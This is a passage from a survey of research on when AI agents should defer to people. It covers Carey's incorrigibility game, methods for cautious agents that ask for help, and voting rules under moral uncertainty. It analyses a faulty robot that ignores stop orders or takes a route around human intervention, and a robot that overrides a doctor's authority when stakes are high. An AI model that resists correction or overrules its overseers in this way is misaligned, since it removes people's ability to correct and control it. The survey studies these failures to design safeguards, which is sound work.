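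Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked through a game of this kind. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to serve a person whose goals only the person knows.) The robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which and gives advice. In 10% of cases, though, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. A faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the person recommends, because both values are higher than 1. The error and the −50 coincide in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. No other case is worth more than 2, so no advice can make the average positive.

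Letting the person order a stop doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey, because the faulty robot's own estimates give it no reason to. Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to obey. The person can now recommend the safe option and stop any robot that does something else, for an average of 0.9. But if the game has a route around the point where the person can intervene, the faulty robot takes it, and the average is negative again.

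The earlier theorems don't cover these cases because they assume that the robot's beliefs about the person's values are correct given its evidence. Carey argues that a wrong starting belief or discount rate could cause the same trouble as a sign error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) supports the point about discounting by proving that, under nearly all the standard models of how behaviour reflects goals, a robot can infer the wrong goals if it has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about how its environment works. For example, a nurse might refuse a dose of painkiller because it would impair the patient's breathing hours later. A robot that assumed nurses cared only about the next hour might conclude that this nurse didn't mind the patient being in pain. The proof concerns whether the inferred goals lead to exactly the right policies, so a small error in the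 discount factor will presumably do less damage.

An agent could check its model of people by following their instructions for a while and seeing whether the model predicts those instructions accurately. Carey considers one such proposal and warns that a system protected against some kinds of error will still fail to accept correction when it has errors of other kinds. He prefers safeguards that depend on one small, verified component to safeguards that depend on all of an agent's beliefs and values being right.

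For the ward robot, such a safeguard could be a fixed rule that a nurse must approve every second dose, whatever the value estimates are. If the robot is 99% sure that the dose is safe and the nurse errs 5% of the time, handing over is worth 7.52 and acting is worth 7.86, so the rule reduces the expected value by 0.34 and takes up the nurse's time. But if the dose is actually safe for only half the patients about whom the robot is 99% sure, handing over is worth 3.65 and acting is worth 1. Ignoring the nurse's time, the rule is worthwhile if the robot's confidence is that badly misplaced in more than about 11% of cases. The robot can't estimate how often this happens from its own beliefs, so its designers need to estimate it from the robot's record.

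### When the person is slow, misinformed or the wrong one to ask

The off-switch game has one person, who is present, knows U and is entitled to decide. In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson (2026) lists four ways deference can fail outside such a game. People's orders may go against their actual goals, someone may have compromised the human authority, the chain of command may be too slow, or it may be unclear.

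In the ward version of the first case, a nurse orders the dose to help the patient, unaware that the first dose was given at nine. Obeying would defeat the nurse's own purpose, but refusing would mean overruling someone who may know something the robot doesn't. The robot can usually do better by telling the nurse what it knows, not just what it has concluded, so that the nurse can make a more informed decision. If a nurse who hasn't seen the breathing monitor errs 30% of the time and one who has seen it errs 10% of the time, sending the readings with the page raises the value of handing over the decision from 1.9 to 3.3.

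Even good judgement is less valuable when it arrives late. If every twenty minutes of waiting again reduces the value by 1, a nurse with a 10% error rate is worth waiting for only if the wait is shorter than 46 minutes. After that, giving the dose without permission has the higher average value. Many hospitals would find this unacceptable, since a nurse's absence doesn't authorise the robot to act. Acting alone would also be reckless if an overdose were worth −60, because its average value would then be −26. In that case the robot should page someone else and keep withholding the dose until somebody answers.

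People can also decide in advance. One proposal for weapons that operate faster than anyone can follow is modeled on advance care directives, in which patients record their treatment wishes before they become too ill to express them. Commanders would take the time to decide what a system may do before deploying it. A doctor could likewise write an order allowing a second dose if at least four hours have passed since the first. Such orders keep a person responsible without requiring a quick reply, but they cover only the situations their writers foresaw.

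The 4 − 7e formula doesn't account for authority. It favours whoever makes the fewest mistakes. Under the formula, the robot should hand the decision to the patient's visiting daughter if she is a better judge of painkillers than the nurse, and decide for itself if it is a better judge than both of them. Yet the daughter has no authority to prescribe for a patient who can speak for themselves. For the dying patient, whose treatment depends on a moral disagreement, it's also unclear what would count as the nurse's error rate. Designers therefore have to specify who may decide before the robot compares how well they decide. They also need a rule for what happens when two of those people disagree.

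Even the right person to defer to can be untrustworthy. In one of Davidson's scenarios, a general orders an AI system to send an army of autonomous vehicles and drones to secure the US Capitol. The general supports the order with a memo from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions bind the executive branch. The memo has come through verified channels and declares the deployment lawful, but the AI judges its reasoning unsound. The AI doesn't know that the new head of the office is an associate of the general. It risks helping with a coup if it obeys, but refusing would put its own legal judgement above that of a legitimate human authority.

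Davidson asks whether the AI should proceed, but it could also wait and seek confirmation from someone who doesn't answer to the general. Waiting could be dangerous in a real emergency. Still, the AI could send the vehicles later, but it might not be able to reverse a successful coup.

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes safeguards that nuclear-armed states developed for similar dangers. Cryptographic checks that an order is genuine would not help here, because the memo is genuine. Limiting how many vehicles any one commander can reach would reduce the damage. Requiring more than one person to approve, or having the system refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality, would also reduce it. Torges notes that commanders often resist these last measures, which restrict the commanders themselves.

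A second approver helps most when a wrong approval would do far more harm than a wrong refusal. Suppose two nurses each err 10% of the time, independently, and the robot gives the dose only if both agree. If an overdose is worth −6, requiring both nurses gives a slightly lower expected value than paging one (3.21 against 3.30), because two nurses refuse more of the good doses. If an overdose is worth −60, requiring both raises the expected value from 0.6 to 2.9. But the second approval adds no protection if both nurses rely on the same mistaken entry in the chart. The general's order has the same weakness, because the lawyer who approved it is an associate of the general.

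## Can an agent learn to be cautious and to ask for help?

Designers can write a rule that a nurse must approve every second dose, but they can't write one for a danger they haven't thought of. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) aimed to build an agent that learns for itself which actions are cautious. They give the example of a self-driving car that meets snow for the first time. The road is more slippery and looks unfamiliar. A sensible driver would slow down, but standard learning algorithms don't train the car to do so.

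### Planning for the worst few guesses

Their method trains many networks to predict rewards, draws N of them at random and plans for the k that rate the agent's policy lowest. Suppose the ward robot again doesn't know whether the first dose was at six or at nine, so half its networks rate the second dose at +8 and half at −6. If it draws two and goes by the lower rating, it gets +8 only when both draws are +8, which happens a quarter of the time. The dose is then worth

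0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × (−6) = −2.5

and the robot withholds it, although the average is still +1. With more draws, the robot has to be surer of six o'clock before it will give the dose.

| How the robot rates the dose | Probability of six o'clock needed to give it |
|---|---|
| Average of all networks | 43% |
| Worse of 2 | 65% |
| Worst of 10 | 92% |
| Worst of 20 | 96% |

If k equals N, the agent plans for the average. The method accounts for uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge but not from chance, so if chance alone decides which patients react badly, the robot gives the dose no matter how many networks it draws.

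The full algorithm has five steps:

1. Train 2,000 networks on the same familiar examples, each from a different random starting point.
2. Draw N networks, find the k under which the current policy does worst, and average their predicted rewards.
3. Calculate each action's *regret*, which is how much more it would earn under that average than the current policy does, and add it to a running total.
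4. Choose each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new draws, 100 times in these experiments.

In the main test, the agents learned to identify handwritten digits. They earned a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, while an eleventh action, "ask for help", always earned 0.25. The agents then saw pictures of clothing or letters and received no more rewards. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help with about 2% of the clothing and 1% of the letters. An agent that planned for the worst case among 20 networks asked for help with 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. It still identified 97% of new digits correctly and asked for help with 3% of them.

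Those figures come from planning for each picture separately. When the agent had to find one policy for all the clothing at once, it asked for help with only 29% of the pictures, because the networks that scored the policy lowest overall didn't score it lowest on every picture. A ward robot using this method should therefore plan for the networks that score its policy lowest for the patient in front of it, rather than lowest across all its patients.

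Asking for help was an action with a small, reliable reward, and nobody answered the requests. The size of the reward strongly affected how often the agents asked. At 0.5, the cautious agents asked about almost every unfamiliar picture, and the most cautious one also asked about 8% of the digits, which cut its accuracy to 92%. At 0.1, they asked less often about unfamiliar pictures and almost never about digits. The designers therefore decide how readily the agent defers, through this reward and through k and N.

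Two harder versions of the task made the cautious choice less obvious. In one, agents could not ask for help, and guessing a higher digit brought a larger reward if right and a larger loss if wrong. The cautious agents guessed lower digits when they saw clothing. In the other, a signal showed whether help was available, and asking for it when it wasn't brought the largest loss in the game. The cautious agents asked only when help was available and otherwise guessed low digits.

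The agents also needed enough training data to learn caution. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, planning for the worst no longer led the agents to ask for help, because the networks hadn't learned that asking reliably brought a reward. With 10% of the digits, planning for the worst had an even stronger effect than with all of them.

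The last task was a simple driving game. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, but in the test they also appeared on it. The more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while the others nearly always drove at full speed. Some of the networks had by chance generalised from collisions beside the road to collisions on it, and the cautious agents based their plans on those networks' predictions.

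These are small problems, and the method doesn't yet suit large ones. It keeps a separate entry for every situation and assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions change the world. Each experiment with pictures took about 50 hours on a graphics processor. The tests compared the method only with an agent that ignored its uncertainty, so they don't show that planning for the worst beats a simpler rule, such as asking for help whenever the networks disagree. But a rule like that needs a designated help action, which two of the tasks lacked.

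In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) have since tried the method on a simulated plant-watering robot that sees its rewards in only half of a room. When cacti grew only in the other half, a standard agent watered them about as often as ordinary plants, although it lost a point each time. In a later test, the robot could learn about cacti, but the unmonitored half also held five new kinds of plant. The standard agent watered one of them four times per episode, more often than it watered the ordinary plants in the monitored half. This plant's code was the opposite of the code for a cactus, which made it look exceptionally good to water. Agents that planned for the worst of ten networks watered it about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants slightly more than the standard agent did. Some of the improvement may come from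 using many networks instead of one, because planning for the worst five of ten worked nearly as well.

### Asking when the outcome could vary widely

Earlier designs focused on when to call a person. In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) proposed HULA, a method that asks for help when the variance of the return reaches a threshold. The agent learns the expected return, Q, and the expected square of the return, M. If an action brings a reward r now and a return R′ afterwards, the total is r + γR′. Squaring this and taking averages gives

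M = r² + 2γrQ′ + γ²M′

where Q′ and M′ are the estimates for the next step. (The paper prints the middle term without the r, presumably by mistake.) The variance is M − Q². For the second dose, M is 0.5 × 64 + 0.5 × 36 = 50 and Q is 1, so the variance is 49. With any threshold up to 49, the robot pages the nurse.

The main advantage of this method is that the agent doesn't need an expert while it is learning. The rival method treated calling the expert as another action, one that carried a penalty. Each agent trained that way made about 70,000 calls during training, more than most people would answer.

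Singi and colleagues compared the two on small grids. Two of the grids were slippery, so the agent often moved in a random direction, but moves that the expert suggested never slipped. In a third, the agent could see only the squares around it and sometimes couldn't tell where it was. The results depended on the grid:

- On a slippery grid with traps, the two methods did about equally well for the same number of calls.
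- On a slippery grid with a dangerous shortcut, the rival did better. It had learned to head for the shortcut and call for help there, whereas HULA had learned to manage alone and went round.
- On the grid with limited sight, HULA did better with a budget of three to eight calls, and the two were similar when they had more.

The shortcut grid shows that an agent that learns without its helper can recognise when it needs help, but can't make plans that rely on getting it. The rival, however, never learned to finish this grid with only two calls for help, because the penalty needed to make calls that rare interfered with learning the task.

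Variance is also only a rough guide to whether help is useful. A dose worth either +6 or +20 has a variance of 49 too, but the robot should give it in both cases, so the nurse's advice would add nothing. If the robot expects the patient to do badly whatever it does, the variance is near 0, so the robot doesn't page anyone, even if a nurse could save the patient. If chance alone decides how patients react, the robot pages a nurse who knows no more than it does. The expert in the slippery grids could remove the chance, but a nurse can't.

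A limit on how often the robot can ask for help makes the threshold harder to choose. Suppose the nurse can answer only two pages a night and four patients come up in turn, for whom perfect advice would be worth 0.8, 0.6, 3.4 and 3.0. A robot that pages whenever advice is worth more than 0.5 uses both pages on the first two patients and gains 1.4. If it saved them for the other two, it would gain 6.4. The value of each page therefore has to be compared with that of the best later page it rules out. Designers can choose HULA's threshold so that the robot sends about two pages on a typical night, but a fixed threshold doesn't rise when only one page is left.

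### Asking after getting stuck

When robots learn by trial and error, people spend much of their time putting things right. A robot arm that knocks a mug off the table can't practise again until somebody picks it up. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, call a state irreversible if the agent can't recover from it alone. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the agent can still recover, and works as follows:

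1. The robot practises until the estimate falls below 0.5. It may then make some random moves, to collect more examples of being stuck.
2. A person resets the scene and labels a few of the states the robot passed through as reversible or irreversible.
3. The software works out the other labels and retrains the classifier.
4. In learning its values, the robot treats an irreversible state as if it brought less than the lowest possible reward at every later step, so it learns to avoid such states.

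A few labels are enough because a robot that gets stuck stays stuck. A person first labels whether the robot could still have recovered at the middle of the run. If it could, it got stuck later, and if not, earlier. Each label halves the stretch left to search, so nine labels cover a run of 500 steps. In a simulated maze with trenches, about 3,300 labels covered 200,000 states.

In two simulated tasks with a robot arm, moving a mug and inserting a peg, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets, or about one for every 25,000 steps. The other methods that could request resets needed many more. With a simulated running robot that could flip onto its back, PAINT needed about 750 resets, roughly as many as a version that was told at every step whether the robot was stuck.

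However, PAINT requests help only after something has gone wrong. That works for a mug on the floor, because a person can pick it up. A ward robot that paged the nurse after giving an overdose would be too late, and it could learn to avoid overdoses only by causing some. The classifier can also miss irreversible states or flag reversible ones. If the robot first meets a kind of trap late in training, it may not recognise that it is stuck and may go a long time without asking for help. In the maze, the classifier marked every area off the route to the goal as irreversible, including areas the robot could leave. This helped keep the robot on the route, but it would have hindered the robot if the goal had moved.

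### Assuming the worst and deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, took a more theoretical approach. Their agent has a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe, who can act in its place. It considers many possible models of the world, with rewards between 0 and 1. At each step, it

1. keeps its most probable models until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief;
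2. rates each policy by its value under the least favourable of those models, and picks the policy with the highest rating, Y;
3. draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world;
4. defers to the mentor if X > Y + Z, where Z is a random positive number, or if Y is 0.

On the ward, suppose an overdose has a value of 0 and a dose that works has a value of 1. Withholding is then worth 6/14, or 0.43. With β at 0.95 and the two times equally likely, the robot keeps both possibilities. The worst case for the dose is 0, so the robot prefers to withhold, and Y is 0.43. If it draws the six o'clock world and a mentor who knows the time, X is 1. With Z spread evenly between 0 and 2, the robot then pages the nurse with a probability of 0.29. It never pages in the other case, so the overall probability is one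 in seven. When it doesn't page, it withholds the dose for now. If nothing changes, it has a 79% chance of paging within ten steps.

If the robot were 97% sure of six o'clock, that possibility alone would cover more than 95% of its belief, so it would ignore the 3% chance of an overdose and give the dose. With β at 0.99, it would still take that risk into account.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of deferring falls towards zero. They also prove a safety result about any event that hasn't happened before, provided that the event isn't too complex for the agent's models to recognise. The probability that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

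(1 − β) / w

Here w is the agent's initial weight on a model that matches the real world until the event happens, after which every reward is 0. Before the event, this model and the truth make the same predictions, so no evidence can count against the model more than against the truth. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the model, and so always rates causing the event at 0.

This addresses the case of the patient with failing kidneys, whom ten networks all rated close to +8. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would still consider a world in which a second dose for such a patient is a disaster, even if nobody had told it what the disaster was. But if a nurse had once given such a dose, the event would not be new and the guarantee would no longer apply.

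If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. In a post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) doubts that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe would be useful. It would need more observations before it started acting, and the researcher Rohin Shah adds in a reply that it might always defer. The full agent also needs far too much computation to build, and nobody knows whether a practical approximation would keep the guarantees.

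More recent theory has looked at narrower problems. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) multiplies together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A robot with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe each night has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for a thousand nights. The goal is therefore for the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero, since shrinking its average error is not enough.

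A mentor may be too expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that can only commit to an action or abstain. The reward for committing can be arbitrarily low, abstaining always earns 0, and similar situations have similar rewards. The agent's average shortfall from the best possible result shrinks with experience, but the bound on that shortfall grows exponentially with the number of measurements that describe a situation. With ten levels for each measurement, two measurements give 100 combinations and six give a million, and a hospital monitor can easily record more than six.

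### Holding back when values object

None of these designs would notice the conflict between relief and alertness, because with equal, fixed weights the dose is worth +1 for certain.

One informal proposal, for AI systems that work somewhat like the human brain, treats this as a separate problem by distinguishing confusion from conflict. An agent is confused if two well-tested parts of its model of the world make opposite predictions, for example that the patient's breathing will slow and that it will stay steady. It is conflicted if its predictions are consistent but it expects a high reward from some parts of the plan and a very negative one from others. In principle, designers could monitor the agent for both.

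One proposal for handling conflict is to rate a plan by the lowest value any part gives it, instead of the average, so that each part has a veto. The ward robot would then rate the dose at min(+8, −6) = −6 and withhold it. Alternatively, a detector could pause the agent when it finds a conflict. People would then suppress each side in turn, see what the agent would do, and reinforce the choice they preferred. It is less clear what to do about confusion. One idea is to pause the agent only if the confusion involves something critical to safety, such as what counts as a correction from a supervisor.

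Nobody has tested this proposal on a working agent. A strict veto would also block almost every action. For example, giving a thirsty patient a drink is slightly bad for their sleep, so the robot would leave them thirsty. Vetoing only actions rated below, say, −2 would fix that case, but then someone has to choose the cut-off and make sure that a −2 for sleep is comparable to a −2 for breathing.

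The table shows what each approach would do in the three versions of the ward problem. PAINT isn't included because it asks for help only after an action has gone wrong.

| Approach | Chance decides | Time of first dose missing | Relief against alertness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse of two networks | Gives the dose | Withholds it | Gives it |
| HULA, threshold of 40 | Pages the nurse | Pages the nurse | Gives it |
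| Pessimistic agent, β of 0.95 | Gives the dose | Withholds it or pages | Gives it |
| Veto by any value | Gives the dose | Gives it | Withholds it |

The veto doesn't help with the missing time because, in this version, the robot has already averaged over the facts within each value. An agent would need to combine the veto with one of the other methods.

### How caution goes wrong

The designs require different things of the person who helps. HULA needs an expert who always knows the best action, whereas PAINT needs someone who can tell whether a robot is stuck and put things back. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs a mentor who acts safely, though not necessarily well. They prefer a mentor to a supervisor who watches and steps in, because people may not recognise a harmful sequence of actions even if they would never carry it out themselves. For example, a nurse might approve a complicated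 dosing schedule without noticing that it is harmful, even though no nurse would write such a schedule.

All three treat the helper's skill as fixed, but it may fall if the agent asks too often, so unnecessary requests may worsen the answers to necessary ones. Under the earlier formula, handing the decision to a nurse who errs 10% of the time is worth 3.3. If constant paging raised the error rate to 45%, handing it over would be worth 0.85, and the robot would do better by acting alone.

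Fallback actions can be unsafe too. The robot withholds a dose rated at −2.5 only because withholding is worth 0. If the patient's pain were bad enough to make withholding worth −3, the same calculation would favour giving the dose. *Learning When Not to Learn* avoids this problem only by assuming that abstaining always earns 0.

An agent can also learn the wrong value for its fallback. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that their networks gave similar values for the help action because it had earned the same reward for every digit. But nothing in the training data showed that it would earn 0.25 for a picture of a shoe. On the ward, withholding the drug might have been harmless for every patient in the records but still be dangerous for one whose body has come to depend on it. The networks would all rate withholding as safe, so the most cautious robot would be the most likely to do it.

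Finally, caution can prevent an agent from learning. A robot that withholds every doubtful dose never finds out which ones were safe, so it stays just as uncertain. The pessimistic agent avoids this problem by watching its mentor. Without a mentor, somebody has to find a safe way to test the doubtful action, such as giving a small dose while a nurse watches.

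## What should an agent do when moral theories disagree?

A small dose given while a nurse watches could show how a patient reacts, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement about the dying patient's second dose. Giving that dose has a value of +8 under the theory about suffering and −6 under the rule against hastening death. Withholding it has a value of 0 under both.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on eating out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know all the relevant facts, including exactly what the money would do, and still not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. This is called moral uncertainty. A *credence* is a person's degree of confidence in a theory, from 0 to 1, and *choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for choosing an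 option according to a theory. The +8 and −6 are choiceworthiness scores.

Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls externalists, think an agent should ignore moral uncertainty. They hold that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever those people believe. Even if externalists are right, their view doesn't help the robot's designers, who don't know which principles are true.

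### Following one theory or averaging them all

The simplest rule, *My Favourite Theory*, is to act on the theory with the highest credence. With 51% credence in the theory about suffering, the robot would give the dose even if the other theory rated it at −6,000.

The rule is also sensitive to how finely the designers divide up theories. Suppose they have 60% credence in the theory about suffering and 40% in the rule against hastening death. They notice that the first theory has two versions, which agree about this patient but differ in rare cases, and they give each version 30%. The rule against hastening death is now the favourite, so the robot withholds the dose, although nothing about the patient has changed. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended a version of My Favourite Theory, abandoned it in 2022 after finding that it can recommend a series of actions that every theory the agent takes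 seriously rates as worse, in expectation, than another available series.

An agent could instead choose the option most likely to be right. This avoids the problem of dividing theories but still ignores how much is at stake. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' cases, Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Option A is fine if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Option C is the reverse, and option B is slightly wrong either way. MacAskill and colleagues recommend B, even though Susan is certain that it is wrong. Jill, the doctor, similarly prescribed a drug she knew was not the best of the three.

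They reach this answer by *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, which weights each theory's score for an action by the credence in that theory:

EC(a) = Σ C(T) × W(a, T)

Here C(T) is the credence in theory T and W(a, T) is the theory's score for action a. With equal credences, the dose gets the same +1 as before.

One objection to assigning probabilities to moral claims is that moral truths, unlike the time of the first dose, could not have been otherwise. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. That digit couldn't have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for the bet. They also point out that people can't always tell whether their uncertainty is empirical or moral. Someone who wonders whether a chicken is a person may not know whether the doubt concerns what chickens experience or what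 makes anything a person, and it would be strange if whether they should eat chicken depended on which it was.

### Putting theories on one scale

The average of +1 makes sense only if a point on one theory's scale is worth the same as a point on the other's. A moral theory can imply that one difference between options is twice as large as another, but this doesn't fix the size of its units. If the designers double every score of the theory that forbids hastening death, all its recommendations stay the same. The −6 could therefore equally be −12. The average would then be −2, and the robot would withhold the dose.

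One remedy is to use something both theories value as a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues show how this can fail, even for two similar theories. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to people who are worse off, here by taking the square root of each person's welfare. A drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. Suppose the common unit is the value of saving both women instead of Annie alone. If each has lived 16 years, this is worth 9 to a utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to a prioritarian. If each has lived 64 years, it is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian. So one prioritarian unit would equal 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

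The philosopher Ted Lockhart suggested treating the best available option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. For the dying patient, giving the dose would then score 1 and withholding it 0 on one theory, and the reverse on the other. With equal credences the two options tie, and they would still tie if the +8 became +8,000.

Critics call Lockhart's use of the best and worst options arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance of each theory's scores. They argue that when there is no fact about how two theories compare, equalising variance is the way to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence. But if the designers apply this method to a single choice between two options, it produces the same tie.

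### Votes and parliaments

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggests imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. Those with 10% of the seats can give up influence on most issues in exchange for getting their way on the few that matter most under their theory. On the ward, delegates for the theory about suffering might accept a strict rule for dying patients in return for more generous pain relief for everyone else.

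A bloc with 51% of the seats would not need to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that each option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes, although in fact the option with the most votes always wins. He calls the model a metaphor and admits that it leaves details open, including how the bargaining would work.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turned voting between theories into working algorithms. In *Nash voting*, a separate neural network represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes for each episode. At every step:

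1. each network casts votes for or against each action;
2. the program multiplies the votes by the theory's credence and takes the action with the highest total;
3. the program deducts the votes from each network's budget.

The networks train against one another, each learning to maximise its own theory's total score.

*Variance voting* leaves no room for tactics, because the program calculates the votes from the theories' value estimates. It takes the action with the highest

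Σ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, Qᵢ(a) is that theory's value estimate for the action, and μᵢ is the average of its estimates for all the available actions. The variance σᵢ² measures how much the theory's estimates differ between actions, averaged over all the situations the agent meets. A theory can therefore still have more influence in a situation where it has more at stake.

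### What the voting agents did

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods on small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit X people. They varied X from 1 to 10, along with the credences in two theories. The utilitarian theory counted everyone harmed, while the deontological one mostly counted harm that the agent itself caused.

| Task | Options | Nash voting | Variance voting |
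|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Do nothing, or divert the trolley into one person | Followed the theory with the higher credence, whatever X was | Diverted more readily as X rose |
| Double | Do nothing, divert it into two people, or push a large man in front of it | Did nothing or pushed, and essentially never diverted | Diverted when the credences were similar |
| Doomsday | The classic options, plus a button that harms a vast number of people | Chose as it did without the button | Never pressed the button, but diverted less often |

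In the double task, diverting the trolley is the compromise. The utilitarian scores are −1 for pushing, −2 for diverting and −X for doing nothing, and the deontological scores are −4, −1 and 0. Nash voting missed the compromise because each network learned to spend its whole voting budget on its theory's highest-scoring option, so the theory with slightly more credence determined the outcome. When the networks trained without information about which theory they would face, they sometimes compromised. Nash voting was also somewhat sensitive to the stakes when each episode contained two trolley problems, because a network could save votes for a more important second problem.

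Variance voting went wrong in the doomsday task. Suppose X is 5 and the designers equalise variance over this one choice. Without the button, the two theories' preferences about diverting are equally strong. The button scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Adding it shrinks the utilitarian preference for diverting to 0.03 and the deontological preference against it to only 0.22, so the agent doesn't divert and the trolley hits five people, even though neither theory recommends pressing the button. The designers could delete the button from the list, but they would have to put it back if they gave even slight credence to a third theory that favoured it. The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem suggests that no voting rule completely solves the problem. Any rule that doesn't use chance, never picks an option that every theory rates below another,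 and ignores irrelevant options must always follow the same single theory.

Picking a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, is worse. If a catastrophic action is best according to a theory with 0.1% credence, and the agent draws again for every decision, it has a 63% chance of acting on that theory at least once in a thousand decisions.

Ecoffet and Lehman also confirmed the problem of scale. Multiplying the deontological score for diverting by 10 changed the behaviour of an agent that maximised expected choiceworthiness, but made no difference under variance voting. Their evidence is limited because they trained each version only once. Nash voting was often unstable, and when it was, they chose the result they judged most representative.

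### Misjudging the next step

A fourth task exposed a failure that affects waiting. A guard protected the large man, so the agent had to lie to the guard before it could push him. The lie was neutral under the utilitarian theory and bad under the deontological theory, though much less bad than pushing. Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method, often lied and then did not push, which made no sense under either theory.

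Q-learning rates an action by assuming that the best action will follow it. With two theories, it makes this assumption separately for each. The utilitarian estimate for lying was high because it was calculated as if the agent would then push the man, but the deontological votes against pushing won at the next step. Ecoffet and Lehman call this the *illusion of control*. They removed it by training each theory's estimates on the action that the combined policy actually takes next. After that, the agent lied without pushing only in rare cases, which they attribute to unstable training.

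The same error could make the ward robot wait forever. Suppose it can put off the decision for twenty minutes, and the extra pain scores −1 on the theory about suffering. If each theory's estimate assumes that its own preferred action will follow, waiting scores 8 − 1 = 7 on that theory and 0 on the other. The average is 3.5, which is higher than the +1 for giving the dose now. Twenty minutes later the calculation is the same, so the robot waits again. But a robot that maximises expected choiceworthiness would give the dose after waiting, so the correct scores for waiting are 7 and −6. Their average is 0.5, which is lower than +1, so the robot should give the dose now.

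### Adding "ask" to the options

These methods always return one of the listed actions and have no special step for deferral, so the robot can page a doctor only if paging is on the list and has a score under each theory. That score depends on what the doctor would do. Suppose the doctor is equally likely to give or withhold the dose, whichever theory is correct, and the delay again adds pain worth −1. Paging scores 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 under the theory about suffering and 0.5 × (−6) = −3 under the other.

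| Option | Theory about suffering | Rule against hastening death | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose | +8 | −6 | +1 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Page the doctor | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Page the doctor, if both theories value the doctor's authority at 2 | +5 | −1 | +2 |

In the third row, paging amounts to a lottery between giving and withholding the dose, so its average can't be higher than that of the better option. Under variance voting, adding paging to the list still changes the result, as adding the doomsday button did. If the designers equalise variance over this choice alone, paging comes last, but including it turns a tie between giving and withholding into a narrow win for withholding.

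Paging could do better if the doctor judged moral questions well. If the doctor sided with the wrong theory with probability e, paging would be worth 4 − 7e before subtracting the delay, the same as when the nurse knew a missing fact. But nobody can measure e, because there are no verified moral answers to check the doctor's judgments against.

The other way to make paging worthwhile is to score who decides as well as what happens. In the last row, both theories add 2 because a doctor has the standing to make this choice and the robot doesn't. Paging then has the highest expected choiceworthiness and also wins under variance voting. It remains the best option if the designers multiply all the scores of the theory against hastening death by any number between 0.6 and 5.

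A robot using My Favourite Theory would still never page the doctor in this example, because neither theory ranks paging first. Nor would a robot that chooses the option most likely to be right, or one that uses Nash voting if it again rules out compromises. Designers who want a robot to ask for help with moral questions should therefore avoid these rules, or require the robot to ask before using them.

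A serious drawback of scoring authority, however, is that the robot would respect the doctor's authority over minor matters but override it when a great deal was at stake. Suppose the dose is worth +80 on one theory and −60 on the other, while authority is still worth 2. Giving the dose then averages 10 and paging the doctor averages 6.5, so the robot would give the dose. To prevent such overrides, designers would have to make the value of authority rise with the stakes or treat authority as a fixed limit on what the robot may decide.

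### Whether the machine should decide at all

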